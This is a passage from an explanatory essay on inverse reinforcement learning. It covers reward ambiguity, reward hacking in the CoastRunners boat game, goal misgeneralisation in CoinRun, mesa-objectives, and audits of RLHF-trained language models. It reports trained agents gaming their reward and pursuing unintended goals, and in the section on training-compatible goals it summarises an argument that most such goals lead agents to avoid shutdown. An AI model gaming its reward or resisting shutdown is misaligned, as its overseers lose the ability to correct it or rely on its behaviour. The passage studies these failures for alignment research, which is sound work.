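As in their examples of failed transfer, the error arises because positive and negative rewards no longer cancel. Suppose a mouse with no preferences presses left and right equally often. Its discount factor is 0.89, but the analyst assumes 0.90. One reward function that fits the analyst's model assigns -900 to every press that leads to C and +1,000 to every step spent there. At 0.90 the two cancel, but at 0.89 the 1,000 is worth only 890 at the time of the press, so every press that leads to C has a net value of -10. Under the mouse's own discount factor, this reward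 function therefore implies a strong aversion to C. With the signs reversed, it would imply a strong attraction.

A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for slipping and a penalty of 100 for not slipping. If the floor slips 10 per cent of the time, as the analyst thinks, the two cancel on average. If it slips 11 per cent of the time, they add up to an average gain of 10 per press.

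Skalse and Abate prove that in both cases no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about the environment. That is a large error, since almost any two random rewards are about 0.5 apart. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where all actions have the same effect.

Small errors in the observed policy are a further problem for the noisy models. A softmax mouse with α at 1 and a reward of 0.01 in C presses right in C 50.2 per cent of the time. If the reward is −0.01, it presses right 49.8 per cent of the time. These policies are almost the same, although the first mouse likes C and the second dislikes it. Excluding tiny rewards does not solve this, because an analyst can use potential shaping to make any reward larger without changing the behaviour.

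All these results describe the worst case, and Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the rewards may weaken them. In the corridor, for example, a soft-optimal mouse with β at 1 likes the food in C and has a discount factor of 0.8. An analyst who assumes 0.9 and restricts the reward to depend only on the cell recovers about (0, −0.07, 0.80), while the true reward is (0, 0, 1). A fairly large mistake about the discount factor has only added a slight dislike of B and somewhat weakened the liking for C.

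### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in random 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven cells. The agents included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and agents that overestimated or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed. Half of the 12 also made random mistakes.

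A neural network stood in for the planner. It took a maze and a reward and returned a policy, so the researchers could adjust either the network or the reward until the output matched the agent's behaviour. They used 8,000 observed policies in each test. To score an inferred reward, they planned perfectly with it and measured what share of the greatest possible true reward this earned:

| How the program obtained the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
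|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Assumed a softmax agent | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the assumption that the agent is close to optimal, the program found almost nothing of value, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version in the row above. Together, the planner and reward described the agent's behaviour well, but the reward alone was useless as a guide to what the agent wanted.

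The gains from learning the planner were smaller than the losses from using a neural network to plan. An exact planning calculation that assumed no bias obtained 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward for the optimal agent, while the two successful learning methods obtained 86.9 and 88.5 per cent. The exact calculation scored between 87 and 99 per cent for all the biased agents that made no random mistakes. It failed badly with some agents that did make random mistakes, scoring 8.7 per cent for an unbiased softmax agent.

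In these mazes, ignoring noise could be much more harmful than ignoring a bias. The scoring may partly explain this. Shah and colleagues suggest that most biased agents eventually reach the best cell, and a robot that knows where that cell is can go there and stay. The robot can then be wrong about the other six cells without losing much.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also used simulated agents, because measuring the accuracy of an inference about real people requires knowing their true rewards, which researchers would also have to infer. They built eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, by changing different parts of the Bellman equation. They then tested inference in 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards.

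When the program had an exact model of the agent's bias, it often learned more about the reward from a biased agent than from a rational one. With 30 observed steps, every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than rationality. This is because a biased agent's behaviour may vary more with its reward. In the corridor, for example, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.85, 0, 1) lead to different behaviour when γ is 0.8 but not when it is 0.9, so an observer who knows that the agent is impatient can tell the two rewards apart.

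Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated car that merges into traffic. The car had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much it valued speed. The table gives the uncertainty that remained after the program had watched it, where 1.386 would mean that the program had learned nothing:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Remaining uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
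| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when their reward gave enough weight to speed, so their behaviour revealed that preference.

This benefit depends on knowing the bias at least roughly. Wrongly assuming a softmax agent could make the program's conclusions worse than if it had used its prior alone. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming softmax choice. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than the softmax assumption.

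That is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors because the two results concern different sets of rewards. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues allowed rewards in only three known states, with four possible values for each. This leaves little room for large positive and negative rewards that cancel out under one discount factor but not under another. An analyst who knows that much about the reward in advance can use a rougher model of the agent.

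## Why can the recovered reward differ from what the designer intended?

An engineer wants parcels in C. She trains a robot on a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, and the robot learns to head for the lamp over C. An observer watches the robot and recovers a reward. That reward may differ from what the engineer wants because her training reward did not express it, because the robot learned something other than the training reward, or because the observer misread the robot. Earlier sections covered the observer's difficulties, which are that many rewards may fit the same behaviour and that a wrong behavioural model may exclude the right one. The other two errors happen before the observer watches the robot, so even a perfect inference would reproduce them.

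### When the training reward is wrong

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

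An observer who applied inverse reinforcement learning to this boat should recover a reward for hitting targets, which would correctly describe the agent. The recovered reward differs from what the researchers wanted because the reward they used in training also differed from what they wanted.

The engineer's robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose parcels arrive in A and the robot has to carry them to C. A robot that shuttles between the two delivers a parcel every four steps, but it spends only one step in four in C, so its training return from A is about 2.4. A robot that carries one parcel to C and stays there earns 8.1, so training favours staying in C over delivering more parcels. An observer who records only which cell the robot is in cannot express the intended reward, because that reward depends on whether the robot is carrying a parcel.

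It is hard to write a simplified reward that no agent could exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two rewards as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only when one of them is constant. But useful unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies, so a simplified reward may be safe among the policies an agent is likely to try.

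*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds on a similar idea. Its method optimises the written reward while keeping the agent close to some reference behaviour, and Laidlaw reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic tests. If the reference were ordinary racing, a boat circling in a lagoon would be far from it.

### When the agent learns a different goal

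An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The researchers trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore required the same behaviour.

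The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The boat in the race behaved badly but scored well on its training reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on its training reward in the new levels because it was pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still acts capably and appears to optimise a different reward. To distinguish it from incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. On a grid of 400 cells, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

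"Reach the end" could mean reaching the wall or simply moving right. To find out which the agent was doing, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The training algorithm also used a critic, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions therefore point to a goal of moving right, and the critic's estimates to a goal of reaching the wall, rather than to the goal of getting the coin.

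The two goals need not match perfectly during training. In another of these experiments, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it collected. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

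An agent may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it can observe that it is losing reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training it shared the environment with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included its past rewards. Doing nothing would have earned it about zero.

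### The goals that training leaves open

A training algorithm is in much the same position as an observer who has watched an agent in only one environment. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's chosen action has the highest expected return in every state it visited during training. This is the feasible set of a perfect maximiser, constrained only by the states visited in training. In CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

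The engineer's robot's behaviour is also optimal under a whole set of rewards. Suppose the robot receives u for each step in C and v for each step under the lamp. During training the lamp always hangs over C, so each step there is worth u + v, and pressing right everywhere is optimal whenever u + v is positive. The set therefore includes both the training reward, (u, v) = (1, 0), and a reward only for being under the lamp, (0, 1).

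If someone moves the lamp to A, the rewards of the three cells become v, 0 and u. By the condition for the open corridor, the robot will leave A for C only if v ≤ 0.9u. If training had picked the direction of (u, v) at random from the compatible directions, the robot would have a 48 per cent chance of going to C and would otherwise stay under the lamp.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that a trained agent's goal is a random choice from those compatible with its training, and use this to predict what the agent would do if it could shut itself down in an unfamiliar situation. If shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning creates a new goal. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown if the discount factor is high enough. The swap affects only states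 outside the training data, so the new goal is still compatible with training. If there are n states to which the agent can keep returning, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among compatible goals. It probably doesn't, and Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour goals that use simple features or that bring reward more often than the intended one. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward, so the agent never loses anything by continuing. An agent that received a small negative reward at every step might have good reason to stop.

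### Training on the worst levels

The simplest remedy is to include training situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often in the test levels. But a designer who has not thought of the alternative goal will not know which situations to add.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find such exceptions automatically. They first explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose every training run starts in A, and the lamp hangs over A in 1 per cent of runs and over C in the rest. A robot that seeks the light loses nothing when the lamp is over C and the full 8.1 when it is over A. Its average loss is 0.081, or 1 per cent of the best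 possible return, so an algorithm that stops within 1 per cent of the optimum may produce this robot.

Their first theorem generalises this argument. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the rival goal can substantially reduce the agent's training reward. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then one of the policies it may produce pursues the rival goal perfectly.

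The proposed remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far its return V falls short of the best possible one:

G(π, θ) = (highest return any policy can earn in θ) − V(π, θ)

An adversary chooses levels to maximise this regret, and the agent learns to minimise the largest regret. Against a robot that seeks the light, the adversary would always hang the lamp over A, and the loss would be 8.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the optimum on this measure, its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, whatever share of them distinguishes between the goals. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

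They tested existing approximations of this idea in three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in a corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. To learn the intended goal, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10 per cent of the levels to separate the goals in the first and third worlds, and about 1 per cent in the second. Programs that kept returning to levels with high estimated regret could learn it when such levels were rarer. In the corner world, all of them learned it at 1 per cent. The strongest program, which also edited levels and knew the highest possible score in each, succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

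In practice nobody knows the highest possible score, so a program has to estimate it from the agent's best attempts. In the world with keys and chests, the agent seldom scored well on levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small. The program that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. A program also cannot replay a separating level that it has never seen, though it may create one by editing.

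All of this requires the training reward to be correct in the unusual levels. If the boat's designers had trained the agent on the courses where its score fell furthest short of the maximum, it would have learned to hit targets even more reliably.

### A finding or an error

Whether a gap between the recovered reward and the intended one is a problem depends on what the method is used for. An engineer who audits a trained robot wants to know the robot's own goal, including anything that went wrong in training. If the audit recovers a preference for the lamp, the method has worked and the gap is a useful finding. But if someone is using demonstrations to learn what people value, the gap is an error, because a robot trained on the recovered reward would pursue something the demonstrators did not want.

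The boat race shows both cases. If an analyst watches the agent in the lagoon and recovers a reward for hitting targets, that reward is a useful warning. But human players also hit targets on their way to the finish, so an analyst who watched them might recover the same reward, and an agent trained on it could end up back in the lagoon. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy for the boat's behaviour, because nearly all people would try to complete the course. Training an agent on a reward inferred from their actions may not keep it out of the lagoon, although copying the actions directly would.

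*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so an agent has to optimise a proxy. Designers can infer this proxy from people's choices. The next agent is then trained on the recovered reward and can exploit any mistakes in it. Some of those mistakes may arise because demonstrators do not always act on what they value.

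An audit can also miss a real gap between the training reward and the agent's goal. Suppose an auditor watches the robot only while the lamp hangs over C and looks for the simplest reward on the cells. The method returns 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, which is the training reward. The engineer will conclude that training succeeded, although the robot is seeking the light. An analyst who studied CoinRun only in the training levels, and whose list of features included the coin but not the end of the level, would report that the agent was pursuing the coin. A match with the training reward is reassuring only if the auditor has watched the agent in situations where the likely alternative goals lead to different behaviour.

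### The behavioural objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's behavioural objective from its mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more concretely "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning". The mesa-objective is the criterion that a trained system itself uses if it works by searching through possible actions or plans. *Mesa* is Greek for "below", because the training algorithm is one optimiser and the system it produces may be another beneath it.

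Only a system that runs such a search has a mesa-objective, but arguably everything has a behavioural objective. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. This is the reward that restates the policy, and Hubinger and colleagues agree that it is neither interesting nor useful.

Two robots can share a behavioural objective but work differently inside. One stores instructions to press right in A, B and C. The other stores a map and a reward of 1 in C, and uses them to work out which way to press. Both always press right in the open corridor, so inverse reinforcement learning returns the same result for both, but only the second contains an objective. If someone swaps the controls and the second robot's map shows the change, it will start pressing left.

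Hubinger and colleagues use this distinction to split the designer's task in two. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the designer wants, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the training objective. The boat is an example of failed outer alignment. The robot that seeks the light is an example of failed inner alignment if it plans its route, but perhaps not if it only has a habit of moving towards bright places. Langosco and colleagues leave open whether their agents search internally, and Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without requiring the system to represent a goal internally.

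Critics of the definition object that nobody has said what "perfect" means. It could mean a method that assumes the agent is optimal, or one that allows for the agent's biases. The definition also does not specify which actions the agent could have taken, or how to choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

One reply is that a perfect method would observe the system in every possible environment, like Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can set the dynamics at will. If the system is a perfect maximiser with a fixed, finite set of states and actions, these observations determine its reward except for scale and an added constant. The behavioural objective would then be a stable fact about the system, and the goals that fit a few tests would only be candidates for it.

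Observing a system in different environments can distinguish between rewards that explain its behaviour equally well in one environment. It can't fully identify the system's biases, because a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R behave identically in every environment. Someone also has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins before moving it to another environment.

There may also be no informative reward that fits the behaviour in every environment. Let x, y and z be the rewards in A, B and C, and consider the robot with three stored instructions. In the open corridor, pressing right is optimal when z ≥ y and x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. With the controls swapped, pressing right takes the robot to A and is optimal when x ≥ y and z ≤ 0.1y + 0.9x. All four conditions hold only if x = y = z, so two environments are enough to show that this robot has no preference among the cells. But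 if rewards can depend on the press, a reward of 1 for right and 0 for left fits every version of the corridor, and the robot appears to have an objective.

A system might also consistently pursue one goal in some environments and a different one in others. The only reward that fits its behaviour everywhere could then be a constant one, although a narrower goal such as "reach the end" would predict what it does in familiar levels.

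The same ambiguity affects other definitions that use the term "behavioural objective". *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* lists several, including capability robustness, which an agent has if it still performs well on its behavioural objective in new environments. Suppose the robot stays in A after someone moves the lamp there. Its behaviour before the move fits both the objective of reaching C and the objective of reaching the light. If the objective was to reach C, the robot has lost an ability, but if it was to reach the light, the robot's abilities are intact and it had the wrong goal all along.

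Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-objective to be the better guide to behaviour in unfamiliar environments, because the system computes its actions from it. But the system may also rely on a faulty model of the world when it computes them. The mouse that wrongly believed there was a wall between B and C stayed in A, although it liked C twice as much. An observer who knew only its internal objective would have made the wrong prediction, but one who also knew its map could have explained the mistake and predicted when it would happen again.

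An observer who looks inside a system also has to find the part that governs its actions. The critic in CoinRun would have misled such an observer, because the agent used it during training but didn't use it to choose moves afterwards.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as human behaviour, which the designer chose with particular situations in mind. Their method, inverse reward design, infers the intended reward from the written one and the environment the designer wrote it for.

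"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that lava is harmless.

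Let w be the weights that the designer wrote, w* the weights she intended and M the training environment. Let μ(w) be the average total of each feature that the robot accumulates in M when it plans with w. The model of the designer is

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w* · μ(w))

This is noisy maximisation again, except that the choice is now which reward to write. The designer is likelier to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values, and β expresses how good she is at this. Bayes' theorem then gives

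P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · μ(w)) / Z(w*)

where P(w*) is the prior and Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w* · μ(w′)) over every reward w′ that she could have written.

Suppose the engineer of the corridor can write either "1 in C" or "1 in A". Her robot starts in A and plans perfectly, and β is 0.1. If she wants the robot in C, writing "1 in C" is worth 8.1 to her and writing "1 in A" is worth nothing, so she writes "1 in C" with probability 0.69. If she wants it in A, "1 in C" is worth 1, for the first step, and "1 in A" is worth 10, so she writes "1 in C" with probability 0.29. If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, reading "1 in C" raises the probability that she wants the robot in C from 0.5 to 0.71.

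The intended reward may also include an amount p for each step in a puddle, where p is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. The training corridor had no puddles, so the robot could not have stepped in one whatever reward the designer wrote. Every term in the formula that contains p is therefore zero, so the three values remain equally likely.

Now a puddle appears in B. Going from A to C is worth 8.1 + 0.9p, which is −0.9, 8.1 or 17.1, while staying in A is worth 0. A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross, and so will one that maximises the expected return, because the average of p is zero. The uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the path with the best worst case, which here means staying in A. They acknowledge the drawback that the robot would also stay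 if the puddle were a pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead.

Computing Z(w*) is slow because the program must solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation is to compute how the robot would behave in the training environment with the written reward, treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

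In tests on small maps, the training terrain was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the researchers then replaced 5 per cent of the terrain with lava. Robots that used inverse reward design with cautious planning entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no feature for lava and only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the labels, which was difficult because the labels do not depend on the measurements in such a simple way.

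Another version of the test resembled the boat race. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but in some of the new cells one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The literal robot went to these cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors indicated.

The method assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of the available features and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. It also assumes that the robot plans with the reward it infers, so it does not protect against a robot that has learned to seek the lamp. It could still help with training on the worst levels, which relies on a correct reward in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods should treat the goal as uncertain in those situations.

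Written rewards are more informative when they come from several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about the same intended reward, so a program can multiply their probabilities. A reward written for a corridor with a puddle in B would give the robot some evidence about p, but the engineer would first have to think of the puddle.

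## What has the method shown about real animals, people and AI models?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated agents, whose true rewards the researchers had written themselves. We can't look up the true reward of a worm or a driver, but for any study we can check what the researchers assumed about the agent, whether the recovered reward is simpler than the behaviour, and whether it predicts behaviour in data or conditions not used to fit it.

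### Worms on a temperature gradient

*C. elegans* worms that have lived at 20°C with plenty of food move toward 20°C on a plate that is warmer at one end, while worms that went hungry at 20°C avoid that temperature. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied how the worms steer. They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates spanning 14–20, 17–23 or 20–26°C and tracked them for an hour.

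A worm has no map of the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing. They assumed that a worm making no effort drifts on in roughly the same direction, and that departing from this drift has a cost. A worm that maximises its reward minus this cost moves from state s to state s′ with probability

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′))

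where p is the probability under drift alone and v is the value of a state. This is close to a soft-optimal policy, with drift in place of random choice. If the observed movements link all the states, they determine v up to a constant, and the reward follows from v. The usual ambiguity disappears, but only because the analysts chose the drift and let the reward depend on nothing except the state.

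For well-fed worms, exp(v) was highest at a steady 20°C. It was higher for warming than for cooling below 20°C, and the reverse above it, so the worms were using the direction of change as well as the temperature. It was also relatively high for steady temperatures other than 20°C, which matches the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, exp(v) was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and they showed no preference for warming or cooling.

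That description is short in words, but the fitted function is a table over a grid of temperatures and rates of change, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring entries similar. By the formula, exp(v) also measures how much more often a worm enters a state than drift would take it there. The function therefore stays close to the behaviour, and is a better description of how the worms steer than of what they want.

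Yamaguchi and colleagues split their recordings into nine parts and predicted each part from the other eight. Temperature and its rate of change together predicted the held-out parts better than temperature alone (p = 0.0002). The method missed the worms' sharp turns because the recordings contain far more data from the long runs between turns. The held-out parts came from the same experiments as the data used to predict them.

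The researchers then bred worms that lacked particular nerve cells. Worms without the AFD cells, which respond to changes in temperature, headed for the cold, and their exp(v) no longer depended on warming or cooling. Losing another type of cell, AWC, made little difference. These comparisons help to show which cells matter, but the researchers fitted a new function to each group, including the starved worms, rather than predicting any group's behaviour from the normal worms' reward.

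The AFD result is also hard to interpret as a change of goal. Removing a sensory cell presumably changes what a worm can sense, but the method can adjust only v, so the damage shows up as a change in what the worm values.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) presents a method for inferring an agent's beliefs together with its reward. The method assumes that the agent does as well as it can according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The paper uses a task from neuroscience in which a target, the "firefly", flashes briefly in a virtual landscape. The agent has to steer to it with only a noisy sense of its own movement, and earns a reward if it stops close enough. An agent that keeps stopping short may overestimate how fast it is moving, or it may not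 find the extra distance worth the effort.

To separate such explanations, the researchers train a neural network to play well under many combinations of rewards, dynamics and sensory noise. They then adjust these settings until the network's choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The researchers cannot see exactly what the agent saw, so the program fills in the most likely observations.

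The result is a short list of numbers, much simpler than the steering it explains. In tests on simulated agents from the family that the method assumes, the program recovered the true settings to within the error expected from limited data. Daptardar and colleagues point out that a good fit to real data would not show that a real animal belongs to that family. The tests also did not measure how well the method predicts a real animal's behaviour, since they used only simulated agents.

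### Bus engines at a different price

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. In Rust's model, running costs rise with an engine's mileage, and a replacement is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. Each month Zurcher chooses whatever is cheaper in the long run, allowing for circumstances that he knows about but that look like noise to the analyst. Hao and colleagues treat Rust's model as an instance of the setting used in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

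Rust described the company's decisions with a few numbers, such as the cost of replacing an engine and how fast running costs rise, instead of a separate probability of replacement at every mileage. He then used these numbers to calculate how many engines the company would buy at other prices, much as the study of Danish car buyers did for other tax rates.

This prediction is easier than most of those in the corridor. For a soft-optimal agent with known noise, the feasible rewards differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between possible next states. Subtracting the same price rise from each reward does not change those differences. The dynamics are also unchanged, so every feasible reward predicts the same new behaviour.

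For example, suppose someone subtracts 0.5 from the soft-optimal mouse's reward each time it presses right in C. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, it will press right there 56 per cent of the time instead of 74. An analyst can calculate the 56 per cent from a reward for food in C, from the table of penalties for pressing left, or from the reward that restates the policy. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the mouse never looks ahead will predict 63 per cent.

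The argument requires the analyst to know how much a dollar is worth in units of the reward. It also fails if engines start to wear out differently, because that changes the dynamics. Rust calculated his figures for other prices, and only a real change in price could test them.

### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) tested predictions on millions of new trips. They modelled the world's roads as 200 million states and assumed that drivers know the network and usually choose routes with a high total reward. In their preferred model, drivers weigh all the possibilities for the first ten steps and assume they will take the best route after that.

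Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may really plan in this way, but the evidence is thin. In tests in nine cities, this model matched 50.3 per cent of driving routes exactly, while maximum entropy matched 50.1 per cent. They counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The form of the reward made more difference:

| How the program chose the route | Numbers in the reward, worldwide | Driving routes matched exactly, nine cities |
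|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | None | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | Set by hand | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number for each link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one number for each link | 360 million | 50.3% |

Even the largest reward, with 360 million numbers, is much smaller than a full policy. A table giving the next turn from each of 200 million road segments to every possible destination would have 40 million billion entries. But most of the reward's numbers belong to particular road segments, so they describe places more than travellers' preferences.

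One of those places is a gate in Nottingham that never closes. The map wrongly marked the road through it as private, and the program learned a large positive reward for that segment, which offset the error. The reward is therefore not evidence that drivers like the gate. If someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the program would send too many people through the gate.

The researchers fitted the reward to trips from part of a two-week period and tested it on trips from other dates. Worldwide, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.8 per cent of driving routes exactly and the fitted reward matched 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The average overlap between predicted and real routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

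These are real predictions, often for new pairs of starting points and destinations. Potential shaping cannot change them, because without discounting it adds the same amount to the total reward of every route between the same two points. Predictions for unfamiliar roads are harder. The program learned a separate reward for each region, and these rewards did worse in other regions.

The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some of what looks like preference may be people following its directions. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, but they expect that some of the recovered rewards still do not reflect what travellers want.

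### The reward behind a language model

Researchers use the method both to train language models and to audit them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes inferring a reward over named features of a response from expert demonstrations, then training a language model on that reward. This improved the original model, and it brought further gains when applied after ordinary training on the demonstrations. But nobody knows the experts' true reward, so these gains don't show that the method found it.

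A recovered reward can be easier to check in an audit of a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements of which response is better. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model without straying too far from its original behaviour. Auditors who do this training themselves know the training reward, so they can compare the recovered reward with it.

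The mathematics is also kinder than in the corridor. Let π₀ be the original model, π the trained one, x a prompt and y a complete response. If training has fully succeeded, then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the pull towards the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the worm's equation, with the original model in the place of drift. Rearranging it gives

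R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

If training doubles the probability of one response to a prompt and halves that of another, the first must have a reward higher by β log 4, or about 1.4β. The only unknown is Z(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Potential shaping can't move reward between steps, because the whole response is treated as one action.

This formula is again a reward that restates the policy, because evaluating it requires both models. To get a shorter reward, an auditor has to fit a smaller function to samples of the models' responses.

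### Good classifiers that are not the training reward

An early attempt was by Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scores non-toxic responses from the trained model above toxic ones from the original. The recovered rewards classified 84.2 and 88.5 per cent of test sentences correctly. As a further test, the researchers trained the original models again on the recovered rewards and measured how likely they were to produce toxic text:

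| Parameters | Before training | Original training | Retraining, good recovered reward | Retraining, poor recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

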